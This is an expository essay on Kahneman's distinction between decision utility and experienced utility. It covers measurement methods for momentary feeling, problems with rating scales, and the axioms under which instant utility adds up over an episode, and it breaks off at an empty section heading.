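# Decision utility versus experienced utility as a test for bias

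## Two meanings of utility and the proposal to judge choices by experience

In economics and psychology, "utility" has two meanings. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which observers infer from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person who lives through it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several co-authors argued that the two can differ, and that the difference can be used to judge whether people choose well. They proposed that a pattern of choice is an error if it predictably leaves a person with a worse experience than an available alternative would have.

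*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) introduces the distinction with a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters in his kitchen. The one on the right works normally. The one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and his gasp and the speed with which he pulls back his hand show that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't expect another, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Their decision utility for him is equal, but their experienced utility is very different. An economist who recorded only which toaster he used would conclude that both served him equally well.

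Few people have amnesia this severe, but Kahneman and colleagues think the patient may be less different from everybody else than people assume. Among other evidence, they report an experiment in which most volunteers with normal memories chose to repeat the longer of two painful immersions in cold water.

### Six kinds of utility

Most outcomes last longer than a moment, and a person can evaluate them before, during and after. These evaluations may differ, so each needs its own name. An expensive dinner can illustrate all three.

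| Term | Meaning | The dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | The weight an outcome has in a person's choices, inferred from those choices | A woman pays for a tasting menu when she could have had a pizza at a third of the price |
| Experienced utility | How good or bad an outcome feels to the person who lives through it | The evening as she lives it, dull stretches included |
| Predicted utility | A person's belief beforehand about how an outcome will feel | On the way there she expects to enjoy every course |
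| Instant utility | The pleasantness or unpleasantness of a single moment, as reported or recorded at that moment | She loves the third course as she eats it, and ten minutes later she is bored |
| Remembered utility | A person's overall evaluation of an episode after it has ended | The next day she tells a friend that it was a wonderful evening |
| Total utility | The value of an episode computed from its moments by stated rules, normally by summing over time | Somebody adds up her pleasure and her boredom across all three hours |

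An episode's utility profile is the record of instant utility over its whole length. Total utility is calculated from that profile, so nobody has to feel or report the total itself. Remembered utility, by contrast, is the diner's own judgment, and she can get it wrong, for instance by forgetting how long she waited between courses. Kahneman and colleagues count remembered utility as a retrospective report of experienced utility, but they judge choices by total utility.

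Researchers also measure the two kinds of utility differently. They infer decision utility from direct comparisons between options or from how much a person would pay. They measure instant utility by asking people how they feel at that moment or by using physiological signs. A single outcome can include separate periods of time. For example, Kahneman and colleagues treat a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it as one outcome. Total utility therefore depends on where an outcome begins and ends, and someone has to decide this before adding up the utility of its moments.

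### From felt pleasure to revealed preference

In its older sense, "utility" refers to feeling. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which point out what people ought to do and also determine what they will do. This claim combines a moral standard with a theory of behaviour. If pleasure and pain governed every choice, people could fall short of the standard only through ignorance or bad luck, and observers could infer a person's pleasures from his choices. Bentham was willing to make this inference, and proposed to count a pleasure that money buys as equal to one that it does not buy if a man had no preference between them.

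Bentham's own definition differed slightly from the modern usage that is traced to him. The encyclopedia entry *Jeremy Bentham* quotes him as describing utility as a property in an object which tends to produce benefit or happiness. Strictly, then, Bentham's utility is a property of an object, such as a toaster, while Kahneman and his co-authors use the word for the comfort or pain the object produces.

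Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth built a theory of the consumer that treated utility as an amount of pleasure. In 1881 Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would continuously record a person's pleasure, with happiness as the area under the curve. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) describes the standard account of this first generation, in which one basket of goods might give a consumer 20 units of utility and another 25, and the numbers stood for quantities of feeling.

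In *The road not taken*, Bruni and Sugden (2007) date the break between economics and psychology to the start of the twentieth century, when the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto reformulated the theory of choice. Until then, they write, neoclassical economics had rested on theoretical and experimental psychology. Pareto replaced the quantity of pleasure with a scale of preference. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, an economist can represent this by giving the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1. Utilities of 100, 2 and 1 work equally well, because they put the drinks in the same order and so predict the same purchases. In general, if a function *u* represents a person's preferences, so does *f*(*u*) for every strictly increasing function *f*. The size of the gap between tea and coffee doesn't affect what the person buys, so a theory of buying doesn't need it. Economists call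 utility "ordinal" when it represents only the order of a person's preferences.

John Hicks and Roy Allen developed the theory of demand along these lines in 1934. Four years later Paul Samuelson complained that their kind of analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted a theory based only on what people buy at given prices and incomes, and it became known as revealed preference.

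Economists moved this way largely because they worried about evidence. Eugene Slutsky wrote in 1915 that economics would have a solid basis only if it were independent of psychological assumptions, since nobody knew whether psychic phenomena could be measured. Hands adds that John Stuart Mill, a strict empiricist, had defended introspection as a source of evidence in economics, but by the early twentieth century the scientific community no longer accepted it as observation. On this reading, economists already respected facts, but what counted as a fact had changed and could change again.

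Kahneman and colleagues reduce the case against experienced utility to two arguments. The first is that nobody can observe or measure subjective feeling. The second is that measuring it is unnecessary, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose the options that lead to them, so their choices provide all the necessary information.

The arguments are in tension, because the claim that people's choices already secure the best experience for them cannot be checked if experience cannot be measured. In practice economists did not check it. Kahneman and colleagues say that the proposition that people maximize utility became a "maintained hypothesis", an assumption that researchers use to interpret other facts and do not test. They argue that the proposition becomes an ordinary empirical claim once there is a separate measure of how outcomes feel. They expected it to be a good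 approximation in many situations and to fail badly in others.

### Consistency and good outcomes

A modern theorist of choice would call nothing the amnesic patient does irrational. The patient is indifferent between two toasters every morning, and this contradicts none of his other preferences. Three years earlier, Kahneman (1994) had argued more generally in *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption* that consistency among preferences is not sufficient for rationality.

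The article contrasts two kinds of criteria for rationality. Logical criteria require only that a person's beliefs and preferences be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks that rain tomorrow has a probability of 70 percent must give 30 percent to its staying dry, and someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must not prefer cocoa to tea. Substantive criteria concern whether beliefs fit the evidence and whether decisions "serve or damage the agent's interests", as Kahneman puts it. He observes that these are the criteria people apply in ordinary speech. For example, a man who calmly and consistently ruins his health strikes his friends as irrational, even if they haven't checked his preferences for contradictions.

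Decision theorists instead judged choices by whether they were consistent with one another, as their best-known puzzles show. In the paradoxes of Maurice Allais (1953) and Daniel Ellsberg (1961), people find each of two preferences compelling, but the two together violate the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Each preference is unobjectionable by itself, so the fault, if there is one, lies in holding both. Identifying the violation does not require asking how the person fares as a result. In an interview with the methodologist Catherine Herfeld, Kahneman likewise described rational choice theory as an axiomatic treatment of logically consistent beliefs and preferences.

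A person's choices can meet a logical criterion and fail a substantive one, or the reverse. The patient with the toasters is consistent but gets hurt, while someone whose preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa run in a circle is inconsistent but may enjoy every cup. Unlike a logical criterion, a substantive one requires a measure of outcomes that is independent of the preferences under examination. Kahneman proposes experienced utility, which he calls one substantive criterion among several. The same decisions could also be judged by their effects on health or wealth.

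The kind of criterion used to judge rationality matters for policy. Kahneman notes that the assumption of rationality supports the view that people need no protection against the results of their own choices. Consistency alone is weak support for that view, because someone with consistent preferences, like the patient in the toaster example, could still benefit from help.

Economists disagree about how many of them this challenge applies to. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, contend that Kahneman described the discipline too narrowly. Many behaviourally inclined economists, they say, use utility maximization as a flexible way of modelling the considerations that might move a reasonable person, without believing that real preferences satisfy axioms of rationality. That correction seems fair. Kahneman's example is a problem for an economist who treats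 the patient's choices as evidence of what is good for him, but not for one who uses utility only to predict which toaster he will pick.

### The experienced-utility test

Under the experienced-utility test, which emerges from Kahneman's work, a choice pattern is an error if it predictably yields less total utility than an available alternative. The argument for this test depends on four premises, though Kahneman and colleagues do not set it out step by step.

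1. Experience is measurable. Observers can record how good or bad a person's moments feel, accurately enough to compare them.
2. Moments add up. A sum over the utility profile gives the value of the whole episode.
3. Some choice patterns predictably yield a lower sum than an alternative that the person could have taken.
4. That sum is the right standard for judging those choices.

If all four hold, the choice patterns in the third premise are errors, however consistent the preferences behind them.

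The word "predictably" excludes bad luck from the test. A family that plans a picnic on a good forecast and gets soaked has a miserable afternoon but hasn't made a mistake. There must also be a real alternative. If the patient owned only the left-hand toaster and had no other way to get breakfast, his shocks would be a misfortune rather than a mistake.

Every premise is easy to accept in the toaster example. The patient's gasp is enough evidence of pain. The two breakfasts are alike except for the shock, so no one has to weigh a long mild pleasure against a short sharp pain. He gets the shock whenever he uses the left-hand toaster, even though a better one is beside it, and the shock brings him nothing of value. Most choices are harder to judge. A year of marathon training mixes boredom, pain and elation, and the runner may care about finishing for reasons that have little to do with how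 any of it feels. The premises therefore need to be examined one at a time, starting with measurement, because moments of experience can't be added up or compared without a record of them.

Kahneman and colleagues limited the fourth premise. They adopt a hedonic reading of utility but do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are our sovereign masters. Their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", which they write is certainly true of some human outcomes, but not all. Bentham took the authority of pleasure and pain as a foundation that held everywhere, whereas this test requires somebody to decide first that feeling is what matters for the choice in question. No measurement of feeling can settle that. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks what could justify the decision. One of his conditions is that the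 measurement must capture everything relevant in the person's experience.

Kahneman later applied the idea well beyond individual decisions. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore whether governments could base economic appraisal on measured experience instead of preferences. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, doubt that decision utility yields meaningful data about how different experiences feel, which is a serious concern for anyone who uses people's preferences to value states of health. In both settings, the measure of experience would guide decisions that affect other people, so a mistaken value judgment at the start would do more harm than it does in a personal choice.

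Kahneman and colleagues return to the toaster example near the end of the 1997 paper, where they discuss consumer sovereignty, the doctrine that people's own choices should settle what they get. They ask whether others ought to respect the patient's indifference, but they do not draw a paternalist conclusion. They criticize one defence of leaving people alone, that people generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom, and the high risk that those with coercive power will abuse it, make a sounder defence.

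## Whether momentary experience can be measured

The experienced-utility test requires a record of how a person feels from moment to moment. Nobody has built the instrument Edgeworth imagined for this, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel. Their methods differ in how often they ask and how much they rely on memory.

### Four ways to record a feeling

Continuous rating gives the most detailed record. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers watched sixteen short film clips, half of them pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half aversive (such as an amputation). The volunteers showed how much pleasure or discomfort they felt from moment to moment by moving a sliding knob that controlled an array of coloured lights. Where a knob is impractical, researchers can ask at short intervals instead, as in a Toronto study where colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort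 every 60 seconds. Both procedures produce a utility profile, but they also make people attend to their feelings, which may change those feelings. Nobody could keep up either procedure over a long period, such as a year of marathon training.

Experience sampling covers longer periods with fewer readings. The National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013) describes the usual arrangement, in which people wear an electronic device for about a week and it prompts them at various times of day to answer a brief survey. If the prompts come at random, the average answer estimates how the whole week felt. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) notes that the method is poor at catching rare events and difficult to use in large samples. If a woman gets six prompts a day for a week and spends twenty minutes of that week at the dentist, there is only about a one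 in eight chance that any prompt comes during the visit. People also ignore prompts while they are driving or arguing, so the missing moments may differ from the recorded ones.

The day reconstruction method avoids interrupting people by asking about their experiences a day later. Kahneman, Krueger, Schkade and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, had participants report what they did and how they felt the previous day, using procedures meant to reduce errors of recall. A summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists twelve items, four positive and eight negative, which participants rate from 0 ("not at all") to 6. The reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This match is good evidence about which activities people tend to enjoy, but weaker evidence that each woman remembered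 her own day correctly, since individual errors can cancel out in an average. The method also gives only one set of ratings for each activity, which may have had good and bad stretches.

Physiological and facial indicators require no answers, so they could in principle provide a continuous record, even for someone who cannot speak. Kahneman and colleagues propose using them alongside reports, and mention measurements of subtle facial expressions. They concede that the measures correlate imperfectly, and suggest that what they have in common can serve as a working definition of instant utility. But an indicator has to be calibrated against something else, because a racing heart may accompany either terror or delight. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, point out that nobody can conclude that happiness is visible in the brain or the bloodstream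 without first assuming that reported happiness means something. Any fault in the reports would therefore carry over to an indicator calibrated against them.

### The 1997 case for measurement

Against the economists' objection that nobody can measure private feelings, Kahneman and colleagues point out that loudness and warmth are just as private, and that psychologists measure them routinely. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, works by presenting stimuli of known strength and asking people how strong they seem. Reported intensity is often a power function of physical magnitude,

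*S* = *kI*ⁿ,

where *I* is the strength of the stimulus, *S* is the reported sensation, *k* is a constant and the exponent *n* depends on the sense involved. If *n* were 0.5, for instance, a stimulus would have to become four times as strong to feel twice as strong.

Kahneman and colleagues base their main argument on the similarity of these functions across people, which they say extends to the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. People who picked their numbers arbitrarily would not produce such regular curves. But two people's reports could follow curves of the same shape even if every shock hurt one of them twice as much as the other.

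Their second argument is that momentary experience has a natural zero, a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. People can recognize this state, much as they can tell when something feels neither hot nor cold. In a standard demonstration, a person puts each hand in a pail of warm water, with one pail warmer than the other. After a while, both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral has shifted for each hand, but Kahneman and colleagues hold that the neutral experience itself is constant. It can therefore serve as the zero that separates moments that add to a person's total utility from moments that reduce it.

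The third piece of evidence comes from colonoscopy patients. During the procedure, 53 of them gave no ratings, and an observer estimated their discomfort every 60 seconds instead. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated .71 with the evaluations that patients gave afterwards. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern, and 0 would be none.) The physicians performing the procedures also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and their ratings correlated .67 with the patients' own.

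Agreement this close would be unlikely if one patient's "8" meant what another patient meant by "3". But neither figure compares two people's ratings of the same minute. They show that an onlooker can tell roughly which patients had a worse experience, which is easier than rating each minute correctly. Pain during a medical procedure is also unusually visible. An onlooker would have more trouble rating the experience of the diner who is bored between courses and politely hides it.

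### Whether the steps on a scale are equal

Even if people report their feelings honestly, the numbers they give may be only ordinal, like Pareto's utilities. Order is enough to predict a purchase, but averages and sums also depend on the size of the steps between the numbers.

A small example shows how much can turn on this. Ten people in each of two groups answer a question with three possible answers.

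| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "Not too happy" | 0 people | 4 people |
| "Pretty happy" | 10 people | 3 people |
| "Very happy" | 0 people | 3 people |
| Average if the answers count as 0, 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average if the answers count as 0, 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Group A is happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is the same size as the step below it, but group B is happier if the upper step is twice as large. Both sets of numbers keep the answers in order, and the answers alone cannot show which set is right. The ranking can reverse because more people in group A are at least pretty happy, while more people in group B are very happy. If one group had more people at or above each of these levels, no set of numbers that kept the answers in order could rank it lower.

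Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that the problem is general. They add that people who tick the same box may differ, since one "very happy" person may be far happier than another. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution in each group. Even then, the ranking of two groups' averages is secure only if both have exactly the same spread. To see why, replace each person's happiness *h* with exp(*ch*), where *c* is a positive number. This keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean μ and variance σ² now has an average of

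exp(*c*μ + ½*c*²σ²).

The variance now raises the average, and it matters more as *c* grows. A group with a lower mean but a wider spread will therefore overtake the other if the stretch is large enough. If the group with the lower mean has the narrower spread, it can overtake the other when the bottom of the scale is stretched instead. In an empirical appendix to the article, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None could be established without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

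Kaiser and Oswald reply with evidence from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia for decades. They checked whether satisfaction in one year predicted what people did by the next. People who gave their home, partner or job a low rating were more likely to leave it, and those dissatisfied with their health were more likely to go to hospital. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, employment and education. The margins were often small. For Germans moving house, for example, the rating accounted for 9.1 percent of the variation and the other variables for 8.9 percent. More importantly, the relationship was close to a straight line in most cases, so each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount.

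These results make it hard to dismiss the numbers as arbitrary, but they concern satisfaction with parts of life, and a satisfied employee may have many dull or irritating hours. A straight line also proves that the steps are equal only if the chance of leaving rises in proportion to the dissatisfaction. Using behaviour to validate a measure that is supposed to be independent of choice is also somewhat awkward. The validation depends on people tending to leave what feels bad, while the experienced-utility test is meant to find cases where they don't. The two are compatible if such cases are exceptions, which is roughly what Kahneman and colleagues expected.

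In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) look for the missing information in response times. Someone who feels wonderful will say "happy" at once, while someone near the borderline will hesitate, so response times can help to separate people who give the same answer. Liu and Netzer tested this in an online survey of about 8,000 people. Those who first answered "rather happy", for instance, then had to choose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". People who chose the more extreme description had, on average, answered the first question faster. This pattern appeared in all 28 comparisons of this kind, and 25 were statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

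Using response times works best for questions with two possible answers. With these, Liu and Netzer could rank social groups by average satisfaction with work and with social life in every comparison they made, and by overall happiness in some. With three possible answers, they could not rank the groups at all. A person in the middle category who moves away from one borderline moves towards the other, so the speed of the answer is ambiguous. Most scales for momentary feeling have many middle categories. Researchers who want to use response times may have to give up fine-grained scales and ask only whether a moment is pleasant or unpleasant.

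Bond and Lang show what rescaling could do in principle, which leaves open how unequal the steps really are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, whose latest version dates from June 2026, asked people directly. In April 2026, 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States answered a question about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They then placed the numbers along a line so that the gaps matched the way they had used the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarize each person's gaps by

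*C* = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest standard deviation possible).

*C* is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In their preferred analysis, the average *C* was 0.17. About 36 percent of respondents said they had wanted equal gaps, and very uneven gaps were rare.

Mild unevenness can still reverse the order of two groups that are close. In the example above, group B overtakes group A once "very happy" counts for more than about 2.33, which corresponds to a *C* of only 0.14. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked how often published results could reverse by reproducing more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60 percent could change sign if every order-preserving rescaling was allowed, but only 25 percent could if the scale was no more uneven than the way people actually use it. Of the estimates that the papers based their conclusions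 on and that were significant at the 5 percent level, almost none could change sign under these plausible rescalings.

Relative sizes were much less secure. The amount of income that would make up for unemployment, for instance, varied substantially even when the ratings were only mildly uneven. This is a serious problem for the experienced-utility test, because total utility depends on relative sizes. Weighing an hour of mild pleasure against a minute of sharp pain requires knowing how bad the pain is relative to how good the pleasure is. Kaiser and Lepinteur's results concern ratings of life as a whole, however, and momentary ratings of pain could be roughly even.

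### When the same number means a different feeling

The meaning of a rating may also change over time. Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with life at 7, loses the use of her legs, and rates it at 4. A few years later she rates it at 7 again. She may have adapted, so that her life feels as good as it did before the injury. Or she may have recalibrated the scale, so that a 10 now means the best life she can still expect rather than the best she could imagine. In that case she feels worse than before, although the number is the same. A decision that led to the injury would look almost harmless if she had adapted, but very harmful if she had recalibrated.

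In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) formally distinguish adaptation, a change in the relationship between circumstances and feelings, from recalibration, a change in the relationship between feelings and reports. Either can produce the same series of ratings, and Prati and Senik write that no study has yet definitively separated the two. They give the example of a New Zealand migration lottery whose winners earned much more after they moved but did not report higher wellbeing. The researchers who studied the winners attributed this to recalibration, but adaptation would also fit the figures.

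Health researchers try to separate the two with the then-test, in which people rate an earlier period again from the present. Imagine that the injured woman now gives her life before the injury a 9, although she called it a 7 at the time. If she remembers that life accurately, her standards have shifted by two points. On her present scale she has gone from 9 to 7, so she is worse off than before the injury, even though both of her original ratings were 7. Another approach is to ask people whether they are more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same, without having them put a number on the past.

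Prati and Senik develop a version of the first approach that also allows for errors of memory. Reported life satisfaction in the United States was roughly flat between 1959 and the early 2000s, but their corrected series rises with national income. In Ukraine, reported satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected series falls significantly after the Russian invasion. They also find that most respondents believed the meaning of "0" and "10" had changed for them.

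The Ukrainian result is easy to believe partly because people already think they know how war feels. Prati and Senik present their series as what satisfaction would look like if recalibration were at work, and do not estimate how much of the pattern is due to adaptation. Their correction also depends on memory, which has its own biases. Their earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, studied more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that people on average understated their past happiness. Happy people remembered more improvement than there had been, and unhappy people remembered more decline.

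Recalibration is less likely over short periods. A patient who rates her discomfort every minute for twenty minutes has little time to change what she means by a 6, although an unexpectedly sharp pain might make her revise what she means by a 10.

### Whether people know how they feel

All these methods except the physiological ones assume that people can tell how they feel. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Daniel Haybron have questioned this. Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes about their own current experience, even when they are calm and paying attention. Haybron, who focuses on moods and emotions, thinks that people can be ignorant of how good or bad they feel at the time. A man who has been tense for months may sincerely answer "fine" whenever his device prompts him, because he no longer notices the tension.

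The colonoscopy results partly answer this doubt. Patients' accounts of their pain agreed fairly well with observers' accounts, which would be surprising if introspection were mostly guesswork. But strong pain is hard to overlook, so the agreement is little evidence that people report faint or constant feelings accurately. How much an error matters also depends on the comparison. If the tense man overlooks his tension equally in two flats, his ratings can still show which flat he enjoys more. But if he overlooks tension caused by road noise at one of the flats, he will rate that flat too highly.

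*Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* recounts survey research showing that reports of wellbeing also change with a person's current mood and with the questions asked just before. Mood distorts answers about life as a whole, since a passing mood shouldn't change how someone rates a decade, but it is part of what a measure of instant utility is meant to record. Earlier questions are a problem for both kinds of measure. Someone who has just answered a question about a failing marriage may report a worse mood, and the question may actually have worsened it.

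### Mixed feelings on a single scale

Instant utility is a single number on a scale from very bad through neutral to very good. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that experience fits this description. A stubbed toe and a humiliating rebuke are both unpleasant, but it isn't obvious that one can be a specific number of points worse than the other. He also asks whether someone who eats chocolate while sad can meaningfully compare the pleasure with the sadness.

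According to Mitrouchev, Kahneman answered that people make similar comparisons between sensations. People can compare the loudness of two sounds that differ in pitch and timbre, although the differences make it harder. Kahneman thought experiments would have to show whether people can also compare physical with emotional pain. He called using a single value for each moment a "tolerable oversimplification".

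Reducing experience to a single number works better for some moments than for others. A father watching his daughter swim on her own for the first time might rate both his happiness and his worry 5 out of 6. A researcher who subtracts one from the other gets zero, the same result as for a man who feels nothing while waiting for a bus. The day reconstruction method records both feelings, but someone still has to decide how much worry cancels how much happiness. This problem is much smaller with electric shocks and cold water, because one feeling dominates.

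Mitrouchev also questions whether the neutral point stays fixed. A woman who becomes rich enough to afford caviar may no longer enjoy tuna as she used to, and what once felt pleasant may come to feel neutral. He grants that this may not be much of a problem in a short experiment, where people have no time to adapt, but he worries that a theory limited to such conditions would be of little use elsewhere.

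### Which comparisons are safest

Comparisons between people need the most assumptions, because one person's 6 must mean the same as another's. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the spacing of people's scales had little to do with age, income or other social characteristics, which suggests that differences in spacing may largely average out in big groups. But they fixed the two ends of the scale, so they could not tell whether one person's 10 is as good as another's. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups report their happiness in the same way, assuming that happiness follows one of the standard distributions. They rejected that hypothesis in every case where the data allowed a test. The colonoscopy ratings are more encouraging, but they concern one kind of pain in one setting.

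Comparing a person only with herself removes that problem, and a short interval leaves little room for recalibration. If the two episodes are also similar, such as two immersions in cold water, she doesn't have to weigh one kind of feeling against another. The steps on her scale could still be uneven. Suppose she rates three bus journeys at the same three points along the route:

- Monday: 6, 5, 6
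- Tuesday: 5, 4, 5
- Wednesday: 3, 4, 9

Monday has the highest sum, at 17, compared with 14 for Tuesday and 16 for Wednesday. But Wednesday would come out ahead if the moment she rated 9 was good enough to count as 12. Monday would still beat Tuesday under any rescaling that keeps her ratings in the same order, because she felt better on Monday at every point.

Such a comparison needs only the order of her ratings. If one episode is a longer version of another, the researcher also needs to know the neutral point. Suppose two immersions feel the same at first, but one continues for another thirty seconds. To conclude that the longer one contains more discomfort, a researcher needs to know only that the extra thirty seconds were worse than neutral, not how much worse.

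## How moments add up to the value of an experience

To say which of two episodes was better, one has to reduce each utility profile to a single value. The second premise of the experienced-utility test is that the right way to do this is to add up the utility of each moment.

When feeling changes continuously, the sum becomes the area between a zero line and the curve that Edgeworth's imaginary instrument would draw. If *u*(*t*) is instant utility at time *t*, an episode of length *d* has a total utility of

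∫₀ᵈ *u*(*t*) d*t*.

Two hours at a steady +3 come to 6. Where the curve runs below the zero line, the area counts as negative.

One could also summarize a curve by, for example, its average height, its highest point or its height at the end. To justify using the area, Kahneman and colleagues set out a few simple axioms and proved that anyone who accepts them must rank episodes by an area of this kind.

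### The axioms and what follows from them

In the table, *f*, *g* and *h* are utility profiles, and *f* & *g* is the profile *f* followed immediately by *g*. The sign ≽ means "has at least as much total utility as", ≻ means "has more than" and ~ means "has the same as". A bold **0** is a stretch of any length that feels neutral throughout.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral stretches | Adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant changes nothing | *f* & **0** ~ *f* ~ **0** & *f* |
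| Better moments | Raising instant utility never lowers the total | If *f* and *g* are equally long and *f*(*t*) ≥ *g*(*t*) at every *t*, then *f* ≽ *g* |
| Separability | Replacing one part by a better part improves the whole | If *f* ≻ *g*, then *f* & *h* ≻ *g* & *h* and *h* & *f* ≻ *h* & *g* |

The axiom of neutral stretches rules out judging episodes by their average pleasure. A delightful hour followed by a neutral one has half the average pleasure of the delightful hour alone, but under the axiom the two episodes are equally good.

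Theorem 1 of the 1997 paper states that, given a technical condition of continuity, the three axioms hold if and only if there is a nondecreasing function *v*, with *v*(0) = 0, such that

*f* ≽ *g* exactly when ∫ *v*(*f*(*t*)) d*t* ≥ ∫ *v*(*g*(*t*)) d*t*.

Total utility therefore still ranks episodes by the area under a curve, but *v* may first stretch or compress the curve.

The proof starts by dividing the longest possible episode into equal slices, with instant utility constant within each slice. Separability means that if two episodes have the same instant utility in a slice, that slice doesn't affect which episode is better. A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 then implies that the value of the whole is a sum of separate functions, one for each slice, *V*₁(*x*₁) + … + *V*ₙ(*x*ₙ). The axiom of neutral stretches makes these functions the same, since an hour at +3 must be worth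 as much with neutral hours after it as with neutral hours before it. The axiom of better moments ensures that this common function never falls as instant utility rises. Making the slices thinner turns the sum into an integral.

Theorem 1 requires only ordinal ratings with a correct zero, which is much less than most calculations with ratings require. The rest has to come from judgments about duration. In Mitrouchev's example, someone judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, so for that person *v*(−5) must be twice *v*(−3). Enough such judgments determine *v* except for its unit.

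The theorem does not specify who should make these judgments. Kahneman and colleagues suggest two ways to understand the theory. People routinely evaluate past experiences, and they can break the rules for doing so, just as they can break the rules of grammar or inference. Economists who associate such rules only with decisions can think of total utility as what a benevolent social planner would try to maximize. Either way, two people who accept all three axioms can use different functions *v* and so disagree about which of two episodes was better.

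A further axiom, cardinality, removes this freedom. Take two equally good episodes and raise instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in both. By the cardinality axiom they remain equally good, wherever in each episode the increase falls. Suppose that an hour at 6 precedes a neutral hour. Raising the first hour to 7 must then be worth exactly as much as raising the neutral hour to 1. In general,

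*v*(*x* + *e*) = *v*(*x*) + *v*(*e*),

and the only nondecreasing functions that satisfy this for every *x* and *e* are straight lines through zero. Total utility then ranks episodes by the plain integral of instant utility, as in Edgeworth's drawing. Kahneman and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2, and they no longer need separability as a separate assumption. Even so, the result is only a ranking. To say that one holiday contained twice as much pleasure as another requires yet another axiom, that the total of two joined profiles is the sum of their separate totals.

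### Verdicts that depend on *v* and verdicts that do not

Imagine a walk in the hills with two hours at +3 and then, after the weather turns, one hour at −4. If the ratings are cardinal, the total is

2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = +2,

and the walker was better off going than spending three neutral hours at home. Now suppose that *v* leaves +3 unchanged but maps −4 to −8, because the steps at the unpleasant end of her scale are larger than they look. The total becomes

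2 × 3 + 1 × (−8) = −2,

and she should have stayed at home. Her ratings and the order of her feelings are the same in both calculations. The verdict changes once the bad hour counts for more than 6.

According to Kahneman and colleagues, an episode with one period of pleasure and one of pain is good overall only if the ratio of the pleasure's intensity to the pain's is greater than the ratio of the pain's duration to the pleasure's. For example, accepting an hour of discomfort for a minute of pleasure is worthwhile only if the pleasure is, on average, more than sixty times as intense as the discomfort. This makes some favourable verdicts hard to believe even without knowing *v* exactly. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction are comparing the intensity of the pleasures and pains, with little regard for how long each lasted.

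One objection to giving duration this much weight is that enough time at a barely pleasant level will outweigh any shorter life, however wonderful. Eighty years at an average of 6 total 480, and a being that lived at a steady 0.1 would pass that total after 4,800 years. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, suggest adjusting the numbers so that excellent moments count for vastly more than barely tolerable ones. In the terms of Theorem 1, this means choosing a steeper *v*. But if *v* reduced 0.1 to 0.001, the barely pleasant life would still pass the wonderful one after 480,000 years. The adjustment works only if the length of a life is limited. Human lives are, so this objection matters more for the theory than for any choice a person will face.

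Temporal monotonicity avoids all these difficulties. According to this principle, adding more pain to an episode can't make it better, and adding more pleasure can't make it worse. Kahneman and colleagues derive it without using separability or *v*. Let *h* be a stretch that is unpleasant throughout, and let **0** be a neutral stretch of the same length. Then

*f* ~ *f* & **0** ≽ *f* & *h*.

Adding **0** to the episode leaves its value unchanged, by the axiom of neutral stretches. Turning those neutral moments into unpleasant ones cannot raise the value, by the axiom of better moments. If the walker's afternoon ends with an extra half-hour at −1 in a cold bus shelter, the longer afternoon is no better than the shorter one, whatever *v* is. It is strictly worse if *v* assigns the half-hour any negative value.

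The experienced-utility test is therefore much more secure when one option is the other plus something unpleasant, as in the cold-water experiment. When the options mix pleasure and pain in different proportions, someone defending a choice can often find a *v* that makes it the right one.

### Why the date of a feeling makes no difference

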